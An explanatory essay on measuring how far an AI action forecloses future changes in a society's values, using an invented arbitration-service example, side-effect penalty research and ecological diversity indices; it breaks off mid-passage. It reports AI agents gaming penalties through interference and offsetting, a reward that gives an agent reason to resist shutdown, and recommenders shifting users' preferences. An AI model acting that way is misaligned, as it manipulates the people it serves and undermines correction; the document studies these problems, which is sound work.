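# Measuring how much an AI action narrows the future development of human values

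## Defining what is to be measured

The moral, religious and political values of a society change over time. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) points out that chastity lost much of its moral weight in Western countries from the 1960s on. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people, select what people read and increasingly make administrative decisions, and some of these actions may make later changes in values harder or impossible. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure this effect, but none is generally accepted, partly because the proposals differ on what there is to measure.

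A *value system* is a set of moral, religious or political commitments that a group holds and acts on. A *value trajectory* is a possible course for a society's values over time. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher (2021) describes a trajectory as a path through a space of all possible value systems. Each point in the space specifies what counts as good or bad, whose good counts, which goods and beings take priority, and what attitude people should take to the goods (such as maximising or protecting them). A society moves through the space when it adds or drops a good, reorders its priorities, or widens or narrows the circle of beings it cares about. For example, fascism narrowed the circle, and the end of slavery widened it or raised the rank of people already inside it.

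Hopster adds that real possibilities, the states that could still develop from the world as it is at a given moment, grow nearer or more remote as they become easier or harder to bring about. *Foreclosure* is therefore a matter of degree. An action forecloses a value trajectory when it makes the trajectory impossible, or much less attainable than it would otherwise have been.

### An invented example

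The following case and its numbers are made up. Four communities each have their own rules for settling family disputes. An AI system runs the arbitration service that all four use, and it may merge the four rulebooks into one. The table gives the share of people who hold each community's values today and the forecast share in ten years.

| Values of | Today | In ten years, without the merger | In ten years, with the merger |
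|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 40% | 50% | 85% |
| Community B | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Community C | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Community D | 10% | 5% | 1% |

These figures are shares of people. The 85% means that 85 people in every 100 would hold community A's values, not that A's values have an 85% chance of winning out. In the forecast, values drift towards A even without the merger. The merger raises A's share by a further 35 percentage points and lowers B's by 20, C's by 11 and D's by 4.

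### How an action forecloses a trajectory

The bluntest way to narrow the future development of values is to remove the people who hold a value. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, describes the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, Pope Innocent III's campaign against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Values can also be narrowed without violence, by controlling what later generations value. New generations have so far failed to inherit their parents' values exactly, and much historical change has come from that failure. People who could choose the preferences of the beings that follow them, whether AI systems or eventually their own children, could prevent such change. The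 merger is less drastic, but the children of community D would grow up without ever seeing their parents settle a quarrel by D's rules.

An action can also leave the people alone but remove the institutions that carry their values. Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity outlawed the Catholic Mass and penalised anyone who stayed away from Anglican services. Elizabeth also executed scores of Catholics, and the two methods tend to occur together. In the arbitration case, once the separate rulebooks are gone, nobody has a reason to train an arbitrator in D's rules.

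An action can also reduce people's means to argue for a value. MacAskill observes that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and that a dictator never has to meet an opponent. A weaker effect of this sort can occur without censorship. After the merger, for example, a family that thinks D's custody rule is the wiser one would have no recent ruling to point to.

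Lastly, an action can destroy the technical ability to switch. Danaher notes that technologies open up some actions and close off others. The extreme case in Forethought's essay is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. A dominant power trains an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution and gives it the police and military power to do it. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. On a smaller scale, if the arbitration service's system overwrites the old rulebooks and files every new case under the merged headings, going back means rebuilding four services from memory.

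### Changing, converging and getting stuck

A measure has to distinguish three things that people often confuse: values changing, values converging by free agreement, and values losing the ability to change.

People's values change in the ordinary course of life. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which argues that AI developers should attend to how people's values develop as well as to their present preferences, collects evidence of this. Large cross-national surveys show that values differ between generations and that these differences are associated with economic security and stable institutions. Adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people care more about close relationships. Choosing something can also lead people to value it more. A measure that counted every departure from today's 40, 30, 20 and 10% as damage would therefore show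 damage even in the table's column where no merger takes place.

Free agreement is harder to tell apart from foreclosure, because both can produce the same numbers. Suppose that families in communities B, C and D read the merged rules, tried them, argued about them and mostly came to prefer them, while the old rulebooks remained available to anyone who wanted them. The shares might still end at 85, 10, 4 and 1%, though nobody would have lost anything. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint that the term "value lock-in" covers two different processes. In one, a single immortal power takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, decentralised competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Competition also differs from agreement, because a value system can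 spread when its holders have more children or a faster-growing economy, and MacAskill denies that either makes a society morally better.

A society can lose the ability to change without any effect on the shares. Suppose the AI system kept all four rulebooks but permanently assigned every child at birth to its parents' rulebook. The society would be stuck, even though the shares could stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10% for a century and its diversity would be intact. A society can also keep moving while trapped, as in a cycle of boom and bust that it has no prospect of escaping.

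Asking people whether they are content is not enough to distinguish these cases. In the AGI dictatorship that MacAskill thinks most likely, the citizens sincerely endorse the regime because somebody designed them to. Any serious measure of foreclosure has to estimate what would happen if a good number of families came to want D's rules again, and a survey can't show that directly.

### What "lock-in" means

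*Lock-in* is the usual word for the end state of this narrowing, in which some feature of the world, here a set of values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. This definition is based on predictable stability and is close to one that Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has used. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman also gave a fuller definition, which Forethought's essay adopts as the best available. Under that definition, there is notable uncertainty before a certain moment about how a feature will turn out in the long run, and after that moment far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability. For values, the possibilities are the values that powerful actors might come to hold.

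To apply this, one would compare how widely forecasts made before and after the action spread their probability. The arbitration table does not allow this comparison, because it holds only one forecast of shares for each case and no probabilities over rival outcomes. MacAskill concedes that there is no threshold for when uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". This matters little for measurement, since a quantity does not need a threshold. A worse problem is that uncertainty depends on what the forecaster knows. A good census of the four communities might narrow the forecast a great deal without narrowing anyone's options, so a fall in uncertainty is evidence of foreclosure only if the action caused it by changing the world.

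In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worked with a different idea, in which one value system or set of ideologies takes control of a region or the whole world and then persists. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of feedback between chatbots and their users, likewise defines lock-in as a "dominant and persistent position" for a set of ideas, and proposes detecting it by loss of diversity. Under this definition, one measures the leading system's share and how long the system keeps it. In the arbitration example, A's share reaches 85% with the merger, against 50% without it. This is easy to compute, but the number of people is a poor guide to control, because whoever writes the merged rulebook may matter more than the 85%.

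Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, wanted something closer to a physical measurement. It defines a feature as locked in over a long interval if the feature stays constant throughout, within reasonable error bounds. The Great Wall of China qualifies, even though some of its bricks have moved. To apply this definition to a value, one would choose a variable that represents the value, set a band around it, and measure how long the variable stays within the band. Formation Research sets the band case by case, which is a problem because a wide enough band makes anything look locked in, while a narrow one would miss the society trapped in its boom-and-bust cycle. The method also gives the same result for a value people keep because they like it and one they keep because they have no choice.

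An entry called *Value lock-in* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives a stricter definition, under which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". This definition requires measuring the ability to change those values. MacAskill rejects definitions of this type because they exclude cases he considers central, in which rulers could change their society but never will. The objection has force, but a measure based only on the probability that values persist would count a free people as locked in if they were happy with their constitution and therefore very likely to keep it. A measure of ability also depends heavily on whose ability is measured. The operator of the arbitration service might be able to restore the four rulebooks at any time, while the families of community D can only write letters.

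Lock-in can affect one person or a whole society. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "reward lock-in" for a single person whom an AI system keeps unnaturally attached to one reward function (a formal stand-in for what the person wants) during their interaction. Lock-in at one scale does not imply lock-in at the other. A society may change even if its members are rigid, as they die and others replace them. Open-minded people may also be stuck with a social arrangement that none of them can undo alone.

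### Why anyone wants a number

MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes before it sets. Ancient China illustrates the idea. Many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, and by the Song dynasty change was still possible but much more difficult. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never offers a metric of social plasticity, and elsewhere in the same book describes the modern world as homogeneous, with something like a single global culture. Without a metric, it is hard to see how the two could resolve their disagreement. MacAskill has since estimated a related quantity, predicting that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. However, this is a personal judgement, and it concerns how good or bad the future might be rather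 than the range of values people might hold.

A number would have at least three uses, and they make unequal demands. Someone who only wants to compare actions, such as merging the rulebooks outright or merging just their filing deadlines, needs a ranking and nothing more. A regulator who wants to set a limit needs a scale on which the same score means the same thing in different cases. Pricing the loss inside a decision asks for most, because the lost options then have to share a unit with the money and time that the merger saves. Part of that price is what economists call quasi-option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one will know more before having to make it. (Few people would pay to keep slavery within reach, so not every lost option need carry a price.)

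The pace of events adds some urgency to this measurement. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Institutions that learn by trial and error over a human lifetime would not have time to find out which of their decisions had closed off future options.

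### Four families of measure

The proposals in the literature fall into four families.

- **Surviving diversity:** how many value systems remain, and how evenly people are spread among them.
- **Reachable states:** which social arrangements people could still bring about from where they are, with what probability and how soon.
- **Speed of change:** how long a population's values take to adapt after circumstances change abruptly, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate for a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant.
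- **Difficulty of reversal:** what it would take in money, time and political effort to undo an arrangement later.

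## Choosing the comparison case and the time horizon

A measure from any of these families gives a score for one future. Narrowing is the difference between two such scores:

narrowing = M(future without the action) − M(future with the action)

Here M is the chosen measure. Before the action, both futures are forecasts. Afterwards, one has happened, but people can still only estimate the other. That other future is the *comparison case*, which the technical papers call the baseline.

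For now, a rise in the largest community's share can serve as a crude measure of narrowing. Community A is forecast to gain 45 points with the merger and 10 without it, so the merger accounts for 35 points. An error in either forecast would carry over into that estimate.

### Three comparison cases

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) introduced the usual way of sorting comparison cases in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted to stop a software agent from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They reduced the agent's reward by a penalty that grew as the world moved away from a comparison state, and they tested several comparison states in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves square by square.

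The simplest comparison is with the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But the world departs from its starting state when the person eats the sushi, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. It did so under both of the penalties that counted lost options or lost value. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. An arbitration service scored against today's shares would have the same incentive. It would score best by holding A at 40%, which means obstructing families who were moving towards A's values without any influence from the merger.

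Comparing with inaction throughout removes this incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent has done nothing since the start. But a different problem appears in a second gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the forecast of the world without the agent, so an agent with this penalty may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the forecast again, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose the arbitration service published a good translation of D's rulebook, and D's share stayed at 10% instead of falling to 5% as forecast. A penalty on every departure from the forecast would give the service a reason to push D's share back down.

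Offsetting depends partly on the measure. It did not occur when the penalty counted only permanent losses, because lifting the vase off the belt incurred no penalty as long as the agent could put it back.

A revised version of the paper adopted a third comparison, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which the agent is inactive for one step only. The comparison case is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything the same up to now but skipped its latest action. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. All the penalties that used this comparison passed both the sushi and the vase tests.

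A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the comparison state. The researchers therefore simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare what happens. Forward simulation is also necessary for the merger, because on the day after the service merges the rulebooks, every family still holds the values it held the day before, and a one-step comparison alone would give a narrowing of zero.

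### What later work changed

Forward simulation was not enough. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, gives the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once the car is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. The agent is penalized for that predicted collision when it accelerates, and the penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. The collision is then the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to stop.

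The arbitration service could end up in the same position. Suppose it overwrites the old case files in March, which will make the four rulebooks unusable within a few years, but keeps a backup until June. A one-step comparison with forward simulation counts the whole loss against the March overwrite. Restoring the backup in April would prevent the loss, but the comparison would give the service no credit for it.

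Later in 2020 the same group changed its advice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends inaction from the start as the comparison case, rather than one-step inaction, because some offsetting is good. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. To prevent bad offsetting, the paper suggests rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose the reward if it put the rescued vase back on the belt.

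In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) doubt that a reward is a good way to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Because the reward continues, it also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. And many tasks, such as running an arbitration service, have no finished state. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

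Inaction throughout still seems the best of the three comparisons for someone who assesses the merger once, from outside, but the offsetting problem returns if a regulator scores the operator every year. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a change long afterwards can do serious harm, because other people have made decisions that rely on it. Twenty years after the merger, people would have married, divorced and divided property under the merged rules, and a service that restored the old rulebooks to match a forecast would disrupt those arrangements.

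### When the system serves a society

In a gridworld, an agent does nothing by staying on its square, but a deployed service has no such option. For the arbitration service, "doing nothing" might mean applying the four rulebooks as before, switching off and leaving families without an arbitrator, or never having existed, in which case human arbitrators would still be at work. Krakovna and colleagues describe the problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent could spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Similarly, comparing a merger with an abrupt shutdown would make nearly any merger look harmless.

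Lindner and colleagues want the comparison case to be a safe policy, while Vika insists that it should describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a formal account of what it means for an action to harm someone, takes a position between the two. It discusses whether Alice harms Bob by not giving him golf clubs. Normally she doesn't, because nobody expects her to give them. But if she is obliged to, the right comparison is the world in which she does. By that reasoning, a service whose contract obliges it to maintain four rulebooks is responsible for letting one decay, even if old rulebooks usually decay. Where there is no such duty, the default is the better choice for measurement, because comparing the service with an ideal one would mix a judgement about what it should do into a measure of what it did.

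*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also uses the default, counting an AI system as influencing people whenever the probabilities of how their preferences develop differ from what they would be without the system. It recommends being more cautious about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

Rivals make the problem worse. Suppose another firm would merge the rulebooks with 80% probability if the arbitration service didn't. A's expected share without the service's merger is then 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78%, so the merger accounts for only 7 points. If the rival were certain to act, the merger would account for none. The rival could make the same excuse, and then neither would be counted as responsible for the 35-point increase.

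Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses the case of Batman, who dies of a heart attack when something else would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still harmed him, because it caused his death and left him worse off than a default. *Counterfactual harm* gives a procedure for such cases, using an example in which Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice hadn't. To find the harm due to Alice, one compares the actual world with one in which Alice does not rob Bob and Eve behaves as she actually did, so nobody robs him. Applying this procedure to the merger keeps the rival's actual behavior fixed and restores the full 35 points.

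Economists would probably use the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have acted. Whichever firm merges first adds 35 points and the other adds nothing, so each firm's value is 17.5. Which figure to use depends on what the decision-maker controls. An operator deciding alone changes the expected outcome by 7 points, but a regulator who can forbid both mergers changes it by 35.

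All of these figures rest on forecasts, and forecasts of values over decades are weak. Better AI may not improve forecasts of sudden shifts in a society's values. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that more capable language models forecast epidemics, housing markets and hyperinflation worse than less capable ones. The result depends on the scoring rule, and the paper recommends rules that take extreme outcomes into account. Sudden shifts in values may well resemble the cases in the paper, and there are far fewer past examples to learn from.

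Small disturbances also complicate the comparison. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger might alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and change who is born. Only predictable effects can sensibly count, because every action seems to have enormous effects when one possible future is compared with another. Lindner and colleagues therefore propose comparing probabilities, averaged over everything the system does not influence. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) would prefer to hold chance events fixed. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, they want the agent not to interfere with the visitor when that would happen, and not to disturb the vase when it wouldn't. Averaging blurs these two cases. They concede that they don't know how to hold chance events fixed outside a simulation. Nobody can rerun a decade of family disputes with the same accidents, so measuring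 effects on a society will require using probabilities.

Forecasters can still reduce the error in the difference by building both forecasts on the same assumptions. If each forecast of A's share has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 8 points and the two errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. If both forecasts use the same figures for births and migration, and their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the difference falls to about 5 points. The estimated difference of 35 points is then more reliable than either of the forecast shares, 50% and 85%.

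### Small losses add up

Regulators usually judge actions one at a time. A rule that forbids any action removing more than 2% of the remaining options would allow a hundred successive actions that each remove 1% of what remains. Half the original options would be gone after 69 actions, and about 63% after all hundred, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

One-step inaction has this fault because each loss becomes part of the comparison case for the next action. Inaction throughout avoids it if the start date stays fixed. A 2% limit on the total loss since that date would allow two of the actions, which together remove 1.99%, but not the third. For all hundred to stay within the limit, each could remove only about 0.02%.

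The hundred actions may also come from a hundred different operators, none of whom has caused more than a 1% reduction, so somebody has to track the combined effect. The arithmetic is also simplified, because it assumes that every action removes the same fraction of what is left. If the four rulebooks can substitute for one another, losing the first may have little effect, while losing the last may have a large one.

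### How far ahead to look

The ten years in the example are a choice as well. If the shares in both forecasts moved in straight lines and stopped at 100%, the effect of the merger on A's share would depend on the year like this:

| Years ahead | A's share without the merger | A's share with the merger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
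| 30 | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A straight-line projection over sixty years isn't credible, but it shows why the choice of horizon matters. The effect has barely begun at a short horizon, and it can be invisible at a very long one because the drift has closed the gap by then, even though two generations would have lived under different values in the meantime.

The choice of time horizon causes a similar problem for systems that optimise over one, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows with recommender systems. Clickbait raises engagement at once but erodes users' trust later, so the harm appears only over a longer horizon. But a longer horizon can also give the system the ability or the incentive to influence users in ways that take many steps.

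Instead of picking a single year, an evaluator can average over all future years, giving later years less weight. Krakovna and colleagues do this in their forward simulations, where the state k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ and γ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ then implicitly sets the horizon. With γ at 0.9 per year, a loss in year 50 counts about 0.5% as much as the same loss today, so this weighting is poorly suited to detecting lock-in.

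The simulation also needs an assumption about what the system does next. If it assumes the system never acts again, it counts a jump without its landing, as Lindner and colleagues put it. If the arbitration service suspended D's rulebook for a month to revise it, such a simulation would treat the suspension as permanent. Simulating the service's actual plans would be fairer. Naiff and Goel consider comparing a whole plan with inaction over the same fixed window. That allows useful short-term repairs, such as closing the door, but misses any effect that arrives after the window ends.

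### Reporting several comparison cases

Since no single comparison case is right for every purpose, an assessor can report several side by side. For the merger at ten years, with A at 85%, the report might look like this:

| Comparison case | A's share in that case | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Today's shares | 40% | 45 points |
| The service keeps four rulebooks and no rival merges them | 50% | 35 points |
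| The service keeps four rulebooks and a rival merges them with 80% probability | 78% | 7 points |

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is a precedent. They scored recommenders by how much users would value the recommended items, judged by three sets of preferences: the ones users ended up with, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They used the random recommender to approximate having no recommender.

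A system trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on the preferences users ended up with, against 5.71 for a short-sighted system. On users' starting preferences it scored −0.08 against 1.99, and on the randomly developed preferences −1.09 against 2.01. Both comparison cases therefore reversed the ranking based on engagement alone. The users were simulated, in a setting designed so that the long-term system would benefit from shifting their preferences. The result therefore shows that the method can detect such a shift, but is weak evidence of how often one happens.

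Carroll and colleagues then added the three scores together into a single training target. For a society, it is better to keep the scores separate, because the sum of 45, 35 and 7 doesn't measure anything people want to know. If two proposed actions rank the same way in every row, the choice of comparison case doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, the assessor should say which comparison the decision is based on and why, and give its start date and horizon along with the score.

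## Measuring the diversity of values that survives

Community A's share of the population is a crude choice for M, the measure in the narrowing formula, because it leaves out what everyone else believes. If A's share is 85%, the other 15% might all hold B's values or might be split among fifty small faiths. Ecologists face the same problem when they describe the mix of species in a forest, and their methods also apply to values. Using them takes three steps: deciding what counts as one value system, estimating what share of people hold each, and choosing an index that turns the shares into a single number.

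### Types and shares

The arbitration example assumes four value systems, one per community. For a real population, an assessor could identify value systems by the labels people give themselves, by the rules they follow, or by clusters of similar survey answers, and each method would produce a different list. Biologists who study gut bacteria have the same problem, because nobody has classified most of the species. *Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) describes how they sort DNA sequences into artificial species with clustering algorithms that are sophisticated but somewhat arbitrary.

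Ecologists have proposed at least one constraint on diversity measures: merging two identical species into one should leave the diversity unchanged. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among the axioms for such a measure. If communities B and C had the same commitments under different names, the measured diversity should be the same whether the assessor counted them as one or two. But value systems are rarely identical, and many are similar.

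The shares can come from surveys or from behaviour, such as which rulebook families ask for when they have a choice, but both can mislead. Leinster remarks that ecologists probably record noisy and brightly coloured animals more often than quiet, camouflaged ones. A count of values based on public posts would likewise overstate how common the values of people who post are. Samples can also miss small groups. In the forecast with the merger, 1% of people hold D's values, so a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99^100). A sample of about 300 people brings that risk below 5%.

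### Effective numbers

The simplest index is a count of the types present, but it can be very uninformative. There are eight species of great ape, as Leinster notes, but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so for most purposes there is effectively one species.

The *effective number* makes this idea exact. It is the number of equally common value systems that would be as diverse as the actual mix. Jost (2006) argues in *Entropy and diversity* that biologists should convert their indices into effective numbers before comparing them. Sixteen equally common species are intuitively twice as diverse as eight, but Shannon entropy, the most common index, is 4 bits for sixteen and 3 bits for eight. The Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different value systems, distorts even more. If a society has 100 equally common value systems and loses half of them,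 the index falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the effective number falls from 100 to 50.

One formula, known as the Hill number, covers a whole family of effective numbers:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of people who hold value system i, and the sum runs over all systems that at least one person holds. The assessor chooses the *order* q, which sets how much weight common systems get relative to rare ones.

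- **Order 0** is the plain count of value systems with at least one holder.
- **Order 1** is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the limit of the formula as q approaches 1, where the formula itself is undefined. It weights each system exactly by its share.
- **Order 2** is 1/Σ pᵢ², which gives extra weight to common systems. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two randomly chosen people hold the same value system.

In the forecast without the merger, that chance is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and its reciprocal is 2.74. With the merger, the chance is 0.734 and its reciprocal is 1.36. The table compares the two forecasts at all three orders.

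| Order | Without the merger | With the merger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.13 | 1.72 | 45% |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.36 | 50% |

Today's shares give a diversity of 3.33 at order 2, so the drift towards A would lower it somewhat even without the merger. The 50% is the additional loss from the merger.

### What the order implies for small minorities

The choice of order matters most for small groups like community D. Suppose the 1% of the population who still hold D's values adopt A's after the merger. The order 0 number falls by 25%, from 4 to 3. Order 1 falls by about 5%, from 1.72 to 1.63, and order 2 by only 2%, from 1.36 to 1.33. An assessor who reports only order 2 therefore treats the loss of D's values as almost nothing.

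Leinster regards no order as right or wrong, since scientists choose different orders for different purposes. Measuring foreclosure favours low orders, which give more weight to rare values. A value that few people hold can spread later, as sustainability did in the twentieth century, and it spreads more easily if somebody still practises it. This reason doesn't apply when one only wants to describe a society as it is.

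Order 0 fails to detect any loss from the merger, and would detect none until the last person holding D's values gave them up. It is also the order most sensitive to sampling error, because missing one tiny group lowers the count by one.

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting the effective number against the order q, and call the resulting curve a diversity profile. If one profile lies below another everywhere, their ranking doesn't depend on the order chosen. In the arbitration example, the two profiles meet at order 0, and the profile with the merger is lower at every higher order. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is open to dispute.

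### Allowing for similar value systems

Plain Hill numbers treat all types as equally different. Leinster and Cobbold object that by this reckoning six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. They add a table of similarities, Z, whose entry Zᵢⱼ runs from 0 for two types with nothing in common to 1 for two identical types:

D_q^Z = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

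The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between a holder of value system i and a person chosen at random, so it measures how ordinary that system is in the society. At order 2, the formula reduces to one divided by the average similarity between two people chosen at random.

Suppose the assessor rates A and B as 0.9 similar and every other pair as 0. Without the merger, the average similarity is 0.365 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.635, and the effective number is 1.57. With the merger, they are 0.887 and 1.13. The loss is about 28%, compared with 50% when the assessor ignored similarity. Most of the people the merger moves go from B to A, and that move reduces diversity only slightly if B's values were already close to A's.

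(Discounting for similarity can only lower the effective number or leave it unchanged, because (Zp)ᵢ is never smaller than pᵢ. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to AI-generated images of places, has this the wrong way round.)

The result now depends on who rates the similarity. People in A might rate B's values as 0.9 similar to their own because both communities favour joint custody, while people in B might rate A's at only 0.5 because A's rules give grandparents no say. Leinster and Cobbold allow such asymmetric ratings. At order 2, only the average of the two ratings matters. Here it is 0.7, so the loss becomes 33%.

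In return, it matters less where the assessor draws the line between one value system and another. Suppose community A contains two equally large traditions that differ only over inheritance. If the assessor counts them as separate and ignores similarity, the order 2 loss from the merger drops from 50% to 36%, although the merger is the same. Rating the two traditions as 0.95 similar keeps the loss at 50%.

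One can even estimate the order 2 number without defining types. Leinster and Cobbold point out that, for microbes, one can do this by repeatedly drawing pairs and measuring how similar they are, without knowing what a species is. The same method would work for people who have answered a questionnaire about their values.

### Similarity from survey data

The largest source of such answers is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed 450,869 people in 105 countries since 1981. In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues used it to build an index of cultural distance, adapted from the fixation index that geneticists use to compare populations. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, the index measures how far groups differ from what we would expect if everyone in the whole population learned from everyone else.

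In its simplest form, the index is one minus the ratio of the chance that two people from the same group disagree to the chance that two people from the pooled population disagree. If 80% of people in one community and 40% in another of equal size approve of divorce, two people from the same community disagree with an average probability of 0.40, and two people from the pooled population disagree with a probability of 0.48. The index is then 1 − 0.40/0.48, or about 0.17.

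That value is large compared with the distances between real countries. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of international business students, used distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues had computed from the answers of 170,247 people in 85 nations. The students' home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. Groups within one country can be as much as 0.12 apart, according to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. A nation is therefore a poor unit for counting value systems, because two regions of one country can be further apart than two countries.

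The distances don't seem to be an artifact of the formula. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained models to predict people's countries from their survey answers, and used the results to measure distance from the United States and from China. They reproduced earlier findings from other methods.

To use a distance d in the diversity formula, one has to convert it into a similarity. Leinster and Cobbold suggest Z = e^(−ud), where u is a constant the user chooses. This choice affects the measured loss. If A and B are 0.15 apart, u = 1 gives a similarity of 0.86 and an order 2 loss of 29% from the merger, while u = 10 gives a similarity of 0.22 and a loss of 44%. A survey can't determine u, because u is a judgment about how different two ways of life have to be before losing one of them matters.

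### Are the world's values converging?

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the survey to test whether values have become more alike. They analyzed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed in more than one round, using the 40 questions about values that every round included. For each question, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages to measure how widely countries differ.

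Countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first survey round and its latest, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

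Most of the divergence came in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but no further in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, while regions have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others.

These results are evidence against the idea that the modern world has something like a single global culture, though only for the 40 questions studied. Jackson and Medvedev also warn that the survey may miss some groups, such as indigenous populations, and order 0 diversity is most at risk in small groups. Their measure is limited for studying foreclosure because it compares national averages and counts every country equally, so it could rise while minority values were vanishing inside each country. A trend over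 time does not establish a cause, so attributing a change to AI requires a comparison case.

### Simulated people and a shared adviser

Qiu and colleagues make the most direct attempt to link AI with a loss of diversity. They propose that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again, so that popular views gain ground with every cycle. Their study includes a simulation, an analysis of real conversations, and a theorem about how much mutual trust would trap a group in a false belief.

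The simulation had 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the group's opinions and replied with its own. Each agent then updated its opinion according to the level of trust in the authority that the researchers had set. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

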